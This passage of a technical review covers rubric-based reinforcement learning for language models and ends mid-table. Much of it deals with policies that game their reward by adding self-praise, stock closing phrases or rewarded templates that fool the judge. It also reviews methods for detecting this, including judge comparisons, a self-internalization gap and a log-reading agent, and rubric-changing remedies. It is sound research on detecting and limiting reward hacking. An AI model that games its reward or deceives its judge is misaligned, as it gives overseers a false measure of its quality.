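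Zhou and colleagues warn that withdrawing the rubric too fast can make training unstable, and that withdrawing it too slowly makes the policy rely on it. They set the midpoint of the withdrawal between 10% and 30% of the way through training, depending on the model. The reproduction used 20% for both policies, and its training data and judge also differed from theirs. A better-chosen schedule might have made the drop smaller or helped the writing policy more.

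### Keeping guided answers out of the group

In RISE-RL, the method that Hou and colleagues propose instead, GRPO compares only unguided answers. The policy writes eight of these. To find important criteria that they often miss, the method multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of answers that fail it and selects up to five with the highest products. In the fever example, the emergency advice has a weight of 5 and two of the four answers omit it, so its product is 10. The product is 4 each for fluids and temperature, and 2 for layout.

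The policy then writes eight more answers with the selected criteria added to the prompt. RISE-RL grades these on the full rubric and keeps those that score above the unguided answers' mean score. A separate part of the update teaches the policy to write the kept answers from the original prompt. It gives more weight to tokens that the policy would be unlikely to write without guidance. A token with probability p without guidance has weight 0.1/(p + 0.1), which is 0.91 for p = 0.01 and 0.10 for p = 0.9.

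The team ends the guidance when the difference in reward between guided and unguided answers levels off. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, this happened after 80 steps in writing and 60 in health. The reward for unguided answers measures the same thing before and after guidance ends, so their average has no built-in drop like RuscaRL's.

Averaged over eight benchmarks, RISE-RL performed best at both model sizes:

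| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 47.2 | 57.1 |
| RuscaRL, as reproduced | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Ordinary rubric training | 56.2 | 67.2 |
| RISE-RL | 57.5 | 70.5 |

To test their explanation, Hou and colleagues also trained a version of RISE-RL that put guided and unguided answers in one group. It scored lower than the usual version on all four writing and health benchmarks they tried. This supports the claim that mixing the answers hurts performance, but it does not show that mixing caused RuscaRL's drop. They estimated uncertainty by testing each trained model three times, which does not capture variation between training runs.

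Each guided step took 6.9 minutes instead of 3.7. In a writing run with 80 guided steps out of 280, total training time rose from 17.4 to 21.5 hours. Ordinary rubric training for 21.1 hours reached an average of 58.2 on two writing benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for RISE-RL, so the extra time does not account for the whole gain. In health, the 14-billion-parameter policy did worse when the guidance never ended, scoring 56.0 on HealthBench, compared with 57.9 for ordinary rubric training.

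Entropy also rose sharply in the successful runs, reaching 3.5 in writing (it had started at 0.9) and 2.5 in health (it had started at 0.5). It fell after the guidance ended, while benchmark scores continued to improve. A sudden rise in entropy is therefore not enough to identify a failing run.

### A collapse caused by the training samples

The Qwen-AgentWorld project trained models to simulate computer environments. Its training collapsed on samples that shared a prefix, meaning that they began with the same long stretch of text. Such samples can easily arise in simulation, because a developer can turn each step of a terminal session into a sample that repeats all the earlier steps. The collapse did not come from the judge or from withdrawn guidance.

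A batch of these samples has less variety than its size suggests, so their updates may reinforce one another and push the policy too far in one direction. Improving the rubric would not help, because the problem is how the developer assembled the batch.

### Reading the measurements together

Four measurements help developers distinguish these failures from reward gaming: the average reward, the spread of rewards within each group, policy entropy, and the quality of answers written without guidance, as assessed by a reference judge. Developers need to record the spread before GRPO divides by it. The division hides a decline in spread because it gives the advantages in every group the same standard deviation, unless all the group's rewards are equal.

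The table gives the pattern to expect from each failure on its own:

| What is happening | Average reward | Spread within groups | Entropy | Outside quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gaming | Rises | May shrink as answers converge | Often falls | Levels off or falls |
| Policy has mastered the prompts | High and flat | Near zero | Often falls | High and flat |
| Prompts are too hard | Low and flat | Near zero | Little change | Low and flat |
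| Judge noise dominates | Roughly flat | Small, and similar to the variation when the judge regrades one answer | No typical pattern | Stalls or drifts down |
| Guidance has ended | Drops on schedule | May change | May rise, fall or fluctuate | Steady if the policy is unharmed |
| Updates are unstable | Drops at an unplanned time | No typical pattern | May change sharply | Falls |

When rewards are high and barely vary, the policy may have mastered the prompts, or it may be filling every answer with the same rewarded template. Only a measure of quality independent of the reward can distinguish the two. If the policy has mastered the prompts, more training on them would add little, but if it is repeating a template, the developer has to fix the reward.

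A small but nonzero spread in a group's scores may be mostly noise from the judge. To check, a developer can have the judge grade the same answers several times and subtract the variance of the repeated grades from the variance within the group. If the standard deviation is 0.06 within groups and 0.05 across repeated grades of the same answer, the remaining spread is √(0.06² − 0.05²), or about 0.03, so most of the variance in the rewards is noise. This calculation doesn't detect a consistent bias, which affects every repeated grade in the same way.

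After a sudden drop in reward, the developer can check whether it coincided with a planned change to the prompts, then test saved versions of the policy from before and after the drop on the same new prompts, without guidance. If the reference judge scores both versions equally, the drop came from removing the guidance. If the later version scores lower, the policy itself has become worse.

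## Detecting the problem during training

Developers cannot detect reward gaming from the training reward, because training optimizes that reward. If answers get worse in a way that lowers the reward, later updates discourage the change. A decline in quality can therefore continue for hundreds of steps only if the training judge fails to detect it or rewards it.

The reward therefore looks much the same in good runs and bad ones. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score on test prompts peaked within 25 steps of the last checkpoint. By the panel's measure, the two policies trained with the strong judge were also near their best then, but the two trained with the weak judge had peaked in mid-training.

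The reward also does not help to compare finished policies. Late in Yang and colleagues' medical runs, the 1.7-billion-parameter model received 97.2% of the available reward on its training prompts and the 4-billion-parameter model 96.9%, although the reference judge scored the larger model about 7 points higher on HealthBench-Hard.

Training loss is no more useful for detecting reward gaming. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of early stopping with learned reward models, describes the loss as falling steadily while the policy games the reward. Researchers have instead tried to detect gaming with a stronger judge, the policy's own probabilities, and an agent that reads the training logs.

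### A stronger judge at intervals

Every 20 steps, Yang and colleagues measured the reference judge's score, the gap between the two judges, the share of criteria overclaimed, and the reward on training prompts. The training reward is useful when testing a remedy because it shows whether the remedy is merely slowing training down.

Counting overclaims adds information because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the gap between the judges' average scores. If the training judge wrongly credited 20% of the criteria and wrongly rejected another 20%, the two judges would give the same average score. At step 600 of the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the training judge credited 87.7% of the criteria and the reference judge credited 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. The training judge alone credited 41.5% of the criteria, and the reference judge alone credited 2.5%, so almost all the disagreements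 were overclaims. A list of the overclaimed criteria also shows the developer which requirements to inspect first.

The reference judge grades only at intervals because of its price. When Yang and colleagues wrote, GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, cost $3 and $15, which is 20 and 25 times as much. The science runs produced 16 answers to each of 64 prompts per step, or about 20,500 answers every 20 steps. Grading all of them with the reference judge would multiply the judging bill by at least 20.

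An evaluation covered only 703 answers. Even at 20 times the price, grading them costs about as much as having the training judge grade 14,000 answers of similar length. Periodic checks of this size would add roughly two thirds to the cost of judging, or less in practice, because the test rubrics are much shorter than the training rubrics. Using fewer prompts would reduce the cost further but make the scores noisier. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 300 prompts has a standard error of 1.4 points. A decline of 3 points, about the size of the one in medicine, would be hard to detect by comparing two such evaluations.

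An interval of 20 steps between checks is short compared with a decline that lasts hundreds of steps, but a sudden shortcut can spread within a single interval. In one CHERRL run, a shortcut spread from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps. That whole rise could happen between two checks, though the second check would show the higher rate.

The test prompts also need to be new to the policy. Almost half of the 703 ResearchQA prompts had appeared in training. The trends were slightly weaker on the full set than on the 368 new prompts, so including the overlapping prompts would have hidden part of the decline.

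To catch faults that the rubric leaves out, developers have to add a comparison that doesn't use it. Mahmoud and colleagues did this throughout training, using GPT-5.4 to compare each saved policy's answers with the untrained model's. In all four runs, the trained policy stayed ahead of the untrained model only on completeness. The results of such comparisons depend heavily on the judge's preferences, as the ProRubric experiments in science showed.

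### Comparing the policy with itself

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge. It works because a model's answers satisfy a rubric much better when the model can read it. The panel scored the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 0.75 when its instructions included the medical rubric and 0.25 when they did not. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The answers written with the rubric can therefore serve as a target, and the measure estimates how close the policy is to writing them without it.

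At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. Its instructions contain the criteria and tell it to follow them without mentioning them. The same policy then computes the probability of every token in these answers twice, once with the rubric in view and once with only the user's prompt. The self-internalization gap is

Δ = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_rubric)

where ℓ_prompt is an answer's average log-probability per token given the prompt alone, and ℓ_rubric is the same quantity with the rubric in view. The average runs over all 3,000 answers. The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view and so finds them more likely that way. As it approaches zero, the policy is coming to write the same kind of answer without help. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two ways of answering,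 per token.

Suppose an answer about the feverish baby has four tokens, and the second is the one that begins the emergency advice:

| Token | Probability with the rubric | Without it, early in training | Without it, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Average log-probability** | −0.38 | −0.96 | −0.44 |
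| **Gap** | | −0.58 | −0.06 |

Early in training, the policy rarely includes the emergency advice unless the rubric reminds it to. Later it includes the advice almost as often without the rubric as with it, so the gap between the two probabilities nearly closes. If the policy then settled on a template that scored well with the training judge but left out the advice, the second token would become unlikely again without the rubric, and the gap would widen. For simplicity, the example holds the probabilities computed with the rubric constant. In practice they change too, and the policy writes new answers at each checkpoint.

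In each of the four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap stopped closing or began to widen midway through training with the weak judge, but kept closing to the end with the strong judge. In every run, it reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the medical setting with the weak judge, the gap and the score were best at the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies (steps 250 and 200, respectively). For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap reached its best value at step 325 and the panel's score peaked at step 400.

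Both measures improve quickly at first and then flatten, and any two curves of that shape correlate strongly, so the correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Agreement on when to stop is better evidence, although the peaks are rather flat. In the smallest policy's medical run, the panel's score was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350, so several stopping points would have worked equally well. Across the three model sizes, the checkpoint with the best gap scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the best checkpoint on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for the checkpoint chosen by the training judge's score.

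HealthBench supports the choice of step 250 for the smallest policy, which scored 0.291 there, almost its best result.

The closing of the gap would mean little if it happened because the answers written with the rubric got worse. To rule this out, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade those answers at ten checkpoints of both weak-judge runs. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, always at least 0.32 above the scores for answers written without the rubric.

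Answer length can't explain why the gap closed more steadily with the strong judge than with the weak one. Length may still affect the gap, because long answers full of stock phrases have many predictable tokens. But if it explained the difference between the judges, the gap should have closed more steadily with the weak judge, where medical answers became 4.1 times as long, compared with 2.8 times with the strong judge.

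The method takes computing time for 3,000 answers per checkpoint but requires no fees for an outside judge. It needs rubrics for the test prompts and a policy that can follow a rubric when given one. It gives only a single number, so it doesn't show which criteria or answers are at fault.

Its main weakness, shared with the reference judge, is that it can miss problems that appear only when answers are judged without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers. The evidence is also limited to six runs of one model family, with no repeats.

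### An agent that reads the logs

The answers may contain clues that neither measure shows. Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) to look for them in CHERRL's training logs. Each log entry contains the training step, the prompt, the rubric, the policy's answer and its total reward. The researchers removed the clean score and the bonus for the planted bias, so the agent had to infer any gaming from the answers and their rewards, as it would in an ordinary run.

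RHDA is a language model that can open any step in the log, compute statistics, write and run its own Python code, and keep a record of its hypotheses. It usually begins by comparing answers from early, middle and late in training. When it notices a feature that has become common, it measures how often the feature occurs at various steps, finds where the frequency rises, and inspects those steps more closely. It then reports an onset step with supporting evidence. If no hypothesis passes these checks, it can finish without raising an alarm.

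In one medical run, the agent noticed that answers from late in training often ended with an invitation containing "feel free". It counted the phrase at several checkpoints, searched the steps around the rise and reported an onset at step 91, which exactly matched the reference onset. In an early trial with a different language model, the agent looked only at the first and last checkpoints of another run. It correctly concluded that the policy was gaming the reward, but it placed the onset at step 631, when the shortcut was already obvious, instead of step 116, when it began.

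Wang and colleagues tested RHDA on the six gamed runs and compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which could also search the logs and write scripts. They also tried step-by-step monitors. These read three answers, with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. The table gives the distance between the reported and reference onsets, in training steps:

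| Detector | Total error | Largest error in one run | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 82 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 167 | 84 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 104 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 136 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 180 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 302 | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 217 (three runs) | 146 | 3 |
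| Step-by-step monitor that also saw rewards | 300 (three runs) | 188 | 3 |

Most of the best version's error comes from the run with the fixed-structure shortcut, where the reference onset is uncertain by 142 steps. Across the other five runs, this version's total error was 38 steps, compared with 94 to 390 for the general agents. The search procedure seems to matter as well as the model, since Claude Code did worse than RHDA when both used Qwen3.5-plus.

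The step-by-step monitors missed the problem in all three medical runs. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in nearly every answer late in training but in few early ones. Showing the monitors the rewards did not help, because they still could not compare one step with another.

RHDA was better at identifying when the change happened than what it was. In the medical self-praise run, the version with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B got the timing wrong by only one step, but it mislabeled the shortcut as a format template. A developer who relied on that label to fix the reward would have fixed the wrong problem, so someone still has to read the evidence.

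Detection costs little. Wang and colleagues give figures for four runs, on which RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus used an average of 1.7 million tokens and cost about 5 cents per run. Claude Code with Anthropic's models cost between 46 cents and $1.56, and the step-by-step monitors cost less than a cent.

The test was easier than ordinary use in several ways. Each run contained one planted bias, which gave a large bonus to answers with a visible feature such as a phrase or a layout. Real judges have many weaknesses at once, and the near misses in the Scale AI runs had no sudden onset to find. The agent also had the complete log, so it could learn what the shortcut looked like from late answers that a developer would not yet have during training.

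RHDA's false alarm rate is unknown. All six test runs involved gaming, and Wang and colleagues report no results for RHDA on the two CHERRL runs in which the policy did not exploit the planted bias, or on runs without a planted bias. Successful training also changes how answers look, so a detector could mistake it for gaming. If 20 of 100 runs involved gaming, a detector that caught all 20 but also flagged a fifth of the other 80 would raise 36 alarms, 16 of them false.

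*EvalStop* measures false alarms, but only in simulation. Its rule stops a run when scores on outside evaluations show that the policy is gaming a learned reward model. In a simulated mix of gamed and healthy runs, the rule caught 99% of the gamed runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Simpler rules, which stopped runs at a fixed point or when the loss leveled off, either stopped 65% of the healthy runs or missed more than half of the gamed ones. Real scores may be noisier than the simulated ones, so the rule could perform worse in practice.

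### What early stopping can save

Once a detector shows that quality has peaked, a developer can stop training and keep the best saved version. In Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter runs, this would have prevented a loss of about 21 points of the reference score in science and about 3 in medicine, although part of the medical difference may be chance. Grading the chosen version again on fresh prompts would give a fairer estimate.

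A developer can identify a peak in the evaluation score only after the policy has passed it. For example, a developer might evaluate the policy every 20 steps and stop training after three lower scores in a row. If the score peaked at step 240, training would stop at step 300 and the developer would return to the version saved at step 240. In a run planned for 600 steps, this wastes 60 steps but avoids the remaining 300. Waiting for more low scores wastes more computation, but stopping at the first one could end a run that was still improving.

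Stopping training early can't raise a policy's peak performance. In the Scale AI medical runs, the policy trained with the weak judge gained at most 0.078 on HealthBench over the untrained model, while the one trained with the strong judge gained 0.105. Stopping the weak-judge run exactly at its peak would therefore have achieved about three quarters of the strong judge's gain. By that point, the policy had also already learned from undeserved credit, which was common in the weak-judge run from the first measurement.

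Early stopping helps least when quality declines from the beginning. In the ProRubric experiments, the appropriateness of medical answers fell steeply in the first 50 steps under the weighted sum, while their coverage improved during training. The untrained model scored highest on appropriateness, so a developer could avoid the loss only by giving up the gain in coverage.

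## Changing the rubric while the policy trains

Early stopping limits the damage from a flawed reward but does not improve the reward. Several teams have tried to improve it by changing the rubric during training, on the premise that a policy can keep exploiting the same flaw in a fixed rubric. If the judge credits headings at step 10 and still credits them at step 500, a policy that finds an easy way to produce them can keep earning that credit for the rest of the run. Developers who added a criterion against self-praise also changed the rubric, but only after they had noticed the policy praising itself.

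Some remedies keep the existing criteria but change which ones count, or how much each counts. Others have a language model write new criteria in response to the policy's answers.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, borrows its name from a technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. At each step, it hides a random fraction f of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judging cost. The reward then uses only the criteria that remain:

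R̃ = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

Here mₖ is 1 if the mask keeps criterion k and 0 if it hides it. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

With five criteria, the fever rubric can lose at most two. The choice of which two changes what the policy learns from the same four answers:

| Advantage | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | +1.41 |
| Fluids and layout hidden | +0.56 | −0.56 | −1.30 | +1.30 |
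| Emergency care and layout hidden | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Under the second mask, training reinforces answer B as strongly as the perfect answer D, even though B omits the emergency advice. This can happen because dropout is as likely to remove a vital criterion as a trivial one. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always count from dropout, but did not test this.

All answers in a group must share one mask, because GRPO compares them with one another. Suppose a group contained two identical copies of answer A with different masks. The first copy would score 8/10 with fluids and layout hidden, and the second would score 3/7 with emergency care and layout hidden. GRPO would then reinforce one copy and discourage the other. A shared mask also makes the total weight of the remaining criteria the same for every answer, so that total cancels when GRPO standardizes the rewards.

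### Why a lead on one criterion suffers more

Yang and colleagues explain the method by the noise it adds. Let δₖ be an answer's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict on it. Before any division, the answer's advantage under the full rubric is Σ wₖδₖ. If the mask hides each criterion independently with probability f, the advantage has

Mean = (1 − f) Σ wₖδₖ

Variance = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

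Suppose two answers each lead their group by 6 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of six criteria worth a point each. At 50% dropout, both leads average 3 points. The first is either 6 or 0, so its standard deviation is 3, while the second's is √(0.25 × 6), or about 1.2. Noisy updates slow learning, so the policy should learn a single-criterion shortcut more slowly than a broad improvement.

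These formulas leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division turns the difference in noise into a difference in average reinforcement. Suppose the other three answers in each group are identical. The leading answer then has an advantage of +1.73 whenever the mask leaves it any lead, however small. A lead on one criterion remains half the time, so its average advantage is 0.87. A lead on six criteria disappears only when the mask hides all six, which happens once in 64 draws, so its average advantage is 1.70.

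The noise argument is weaker for a template that earns credit on many prompts, because each prompt has its own mask. If 32 of the 64 rubrics in a step reward a clear layout, 50% dropout still leaves that criterion in about 16 of them, so training can reinforce headings at every step. Yang and colleagues present the argument as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

### A slower decline

The runs without dropout are the ones in which the reference judge's score peaked and then fell. This table compares the average reference scores from steps 400 to 600, in percent:

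| Field and model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest model, 50% dropout gained 2.0 points in medicine (calculated before rounding) and 7.0 in science. Results for the smaller models are mixed, and the better dropout fraction depends on both model size and field. The medical gains may be partly chance, because the repeat of the 4B run with 50% dropout did no better than the run without dropout. The science gains are more convincing, since both fractions helped at all three sizes.

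Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. All three 8B science runs peaked near step 200, at similar scores. By step 600, the reference score had fallen 16.4 points with 50% dropout, to about 53%, and 21.5 points without dropout. The training judge still wrongly credited 34.7% of the criteria with dropout, compared with 43.4% without it. The advantage persisted when the 8B runs were extended to two full passes through the data, so dropout probably did more than delay the same decline by a few hundred steps.

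In medicine, the team also tried other fractions. Average scores were above the baseline at every setting from 20% to 50%, but 0.5 points below it at 60%. At 60%, a typical medical rubric would keep only about 12 of its 30 criteria, and Yang and colleagues suggest that these no longer cover everything that matters. But most of the differences between fractions are smaller than the 3 points that separated the two identical 4B runs, so the results don't show precisely which fraction is best.

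The evaluation is fairly independent of training because it uses a different judge and different rubrics, but it includes no rubric-free comparison. Dropout can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions, but ProRubric's failure clauses can.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested random dropout separately while training Qwen3-4B to write stories. On one benchmark, dropout raised the policy's win rate against the untrained model from 57.5% to 65.7%. On another, with the same evaluation judge, the win rate fell from 61.1% to 55.4%.

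### Near-copies and reweighting

Hiding one criterion achieves little if another criterion rewards the same thing. For example, RubricHub's rubric on nursemaid's elbow has three criteria about how rare the injury becomes in older children. If each criterion is dropped independently with 50% probability, all three are hidden only one time in eight. The problem seems common. On saved answers to eight science prompts, hiding half of the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward within a group.

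Block dropout hides similar criteria together. Before training, software converts the text of each criterion into a vector and links criteria whose vectors are similar. Linked criteria form a block, which the mask either keeps or hides whole. The three criteria on nursemaid's elbow form one block, so the mask hides all three about half the time.

Block dropout raised the reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout at the same rate, across all six combinations of field and model size. The largest gain, for the 4B model in medicine, is also the least certain. The team ran each method twice in that setting and reported the gain from the later runs, where block dropout scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout 23.1. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

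A method called POW3R shifts weight toward criteria on which the answers in a group differ, so a criterion that 8 of 16 answers meet gains weight relative to one that 15 meet. This should help GRPO separate the answers. In Yang and colleagues' medical test, however, POW3R averaged 27.0, below the 28.2 of the ordinary weighted sum, and it overclaimed more than any other run. A criterion may divide the group because the policy has begun to exploit it in some answers, in which case POW3R would speed up the gaming. This result is weak evidence against POW3R itself, because it comes from a single run of a simplified version that did not smooth the weights over time.

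### Adding criteria on a schedule

In Rubric Curriculum RL, Motwani and colleagues at Oxford and Microsoft also fix the criteria in advance, specifying them by hand. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half of the total weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with five active criteria, each older one counts for 1/8.

The interval comes from an experiment that trained each policy on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked near step 100 and then declined. The schedule is meant to introduce the next criterion before the decline begins, while keeping earlier criteria in the reward so that the policy keeps performing well on them.

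The method also changes how the judge scores. A frozen copy of the original model compares each pair of answers on one criterion at a time, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so a prompt needs 364 comparisons once 13 criteria are active.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2, rather than human annotators, compared the trained model with a policy trained on a fixed rubric, and preferred the former in 71.4% of comparisons. The trained model's policy entropy ended at 93% of its initial value, compared with 73% for the fixed-rubric policy. The conference abstract of *Rubric Curriculum RL* says the baselines plateau or collapse, but in the full paper's main comparison the fixed-rubric policy levels off rather than collapsing,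 with a win rate of 55–65% against the untrained model.

The schedule's own contribution varies. These are the win rates against the untrained model on FictionBench, a story-writing benchmark, and the improvements in HealthBench score:

| Training reward | FictionBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, ordinary scores | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| Schedule, ordinary scores | 55.7% | +13.4% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | not reported |
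| Schedule and pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | +14.6% |

Comparing answers in pairs accounted for most of the gain in fiction, while the schedule alone accounted for most of it in health. The health result is less independent than the fiction one because the researchers built their 13 general criteria from HealthBench's rubrics.

### Criteria written from the policy's answers

A schedule can only introduce criteria that someone thought of beforehand. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method in which a language model writes new criteria at every training step. The method samples eight answers from the current policy and eight from a control, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the answers in pairs, one from each source, and lists differences that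 the rubric does not cover. It turns these into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria per prompt. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then grades the answers on both the human-written criteria and the new ones.

This kind of comparison can reveal a new habit before developers notice it. o3-mini's instructions are to write criteria that separate helpful answers from ones "gaming the system", and one criterion it produced was to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

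Rezaei and colleagues support the approach with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training. If g is the update direction under the true reward and ĝ the direction under the rubric, then

‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × Σ|wₖ|

where the sum runs over the missing criteria and the first factor measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion shrinks the sum. The bound assumes that the judge grades correctly and that every added criterion belongs to the true reward with the right weight.

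A criterion based on an answer can also repeat that answer's mistakes. In the paper's example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. The paper treats the statement that only carbon dioxide does this as a good feature that the rubric overlooks. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that statement would reward an error. The risk is real because o3-mini is instructed not to introduce criteria from its own knowledge.

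The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday and expert prompts. A different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used only human-written criteria to grade answers to new prompts. Compared with training on the human-written rubrics alone, OnlineRubrics with the previous policy as the control raised the score from 61.0 to 63.2 on everyday prompts and from 39.2 to 41.5 on expert ones.

On AlpacaEval, a public benchmark that compares answers without a rubric, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. With the benchmark's correction for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the uncorrected gain. Adding a fixed set of general requirements to every rubric gave a corrected win rate of 30.3%, but did worse on most of the other tests.

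### Evolving rubrics for research reports

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a report with citations. For these tasks, a rubric written from memory may be out of date or miss the evidence. Before training, the method therefore retrieves documents for each question, and a language model uses them to write a first set of criteria. Most training prompts start with such criteria, which remain in use throughout training.

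At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's answers to a prompt, the search results behind them, and the current criteria. It then writes positive criteria for strengths or newly found facts and negative ones for undesirable behavior. For example, a negative criterion can penalize a policy that copies passages verbatim from its sources so that its citations always match the text.

To limit the amount of grading, the method scores the answers and deletes any evolving criterion on which they all score the same. Of the rest, it keeps only the criteria whose scores have the highest standard deviations. This selection resembles POW3R's weighting and could have the same weakness. It could also delete a penalty that is working. If the policy stops copying because of a penalty, all answers score the same on that criterion and the method removes it. The policy could then start copying again until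 GPT-4.1 writes a new penalty.

DR Tulu's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.9 on four public benchmarks after learning from example reports and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research averaged 64.9. People wrote or checked the benchmarks' rubrics, so the gain was not measured with criteria that the method invented. But the gain reflects all of the reinforcement learning, including separate rewards for format, searching and citations, not just the evolving rubrics.

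### A generator that trains with the policy

OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu rely on a strong outside model to write criteria, while *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains its own generator. The generator and the policy share one base model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, and each has a small set of additional weights.

At each step, the policy writes several answers to a medical prompt and the generator writes several rubrics. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. A rubric's reward has four equal parts: how widely it spreads the answers' scores, how varied its criteria are, how closely it resembles a rubric written in advance, and how much the answers' scores on that earlier rubric rise when the policy revises them using the new one. GRPO then updates both models.

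The last two parts tie the generator's reward to an outside standard. Ding and colleagues also tested a self-supervised version that removes this tie by dropping the similarity requirement and using the generated rubric itself to measure the improvement from revision. No part of the generator's reward then measures answer quality. Suppose the generator writes the criterion "ends with a blessing" for the fever prompt, and two of the four answers meet it. The criterion spreads the scores, and the policy can easily revise the other two answers to meet it, so the generator earns a high reward for a useless criterion.

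The results for the 4-billion-parameter model show what the tie contributes. FollowBench tests instruction following, and the other two benchmarks are medical:

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Imitation of example answers | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Then fixed rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Then EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
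| Then EvoRubrics, self-supervised | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without the outside standard, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench-Hard, which resembles the training data. On the other two benchmarks, it scored below the imitation-trained model it started from. One would expect this if the generator had drifted toward criteria that suit only the training prompts. Ding and colleagues also report that the generator drifted toward safety, which medical rubrics emphasize, and they warn that two models with a shared base may amplify each other's biases.

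Training the generator explains only part of the gain over fixed rubrics. An untrained generator also beat them, though by less. It writes new rubrics at every step, so the policy's target still changes.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge could score well on all these benchmarks. Each result also comes from a single run.

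Ding and colleagues also ran a separate test of OnlineRubrics. On HealthBench-Hard, it scored slightly lower than fixed rubrics with the larger base model (37.7 against 38.3) and far lower with the smaller one (8.0 against 27.8). They gave OnlineRubrics the same training settings as their own policy, which may not have suited it.

### Whether a changing rubric can be gamed

New criteria do not change the judge, so self-praise that sways it on an old criterion may sway it just as easily on one written today. Motwani and colleagues express the role of the judge in a formula for how much quality one gains by letting it choose between two answers:

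Gain = μ × ν

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two of the policy's answers, and ν is how often the judge prefers the better one, weighted by the size of the difference, minus one half. If answers differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.04. The gain falls to zero if the answers become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the policy learns to fool the judge, and the judge is then right only 45% of the time, the gain is −0.01 and training makes the answers worse. Changing the rubric can help by pointing the judge to differences it can recognize, but it can't guarantee that ν stays positive.

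It therefore matters whether the final evaluation used judges and criteria that played no part in training:

| Method | Who writes the criteria | When they change | Training judge | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
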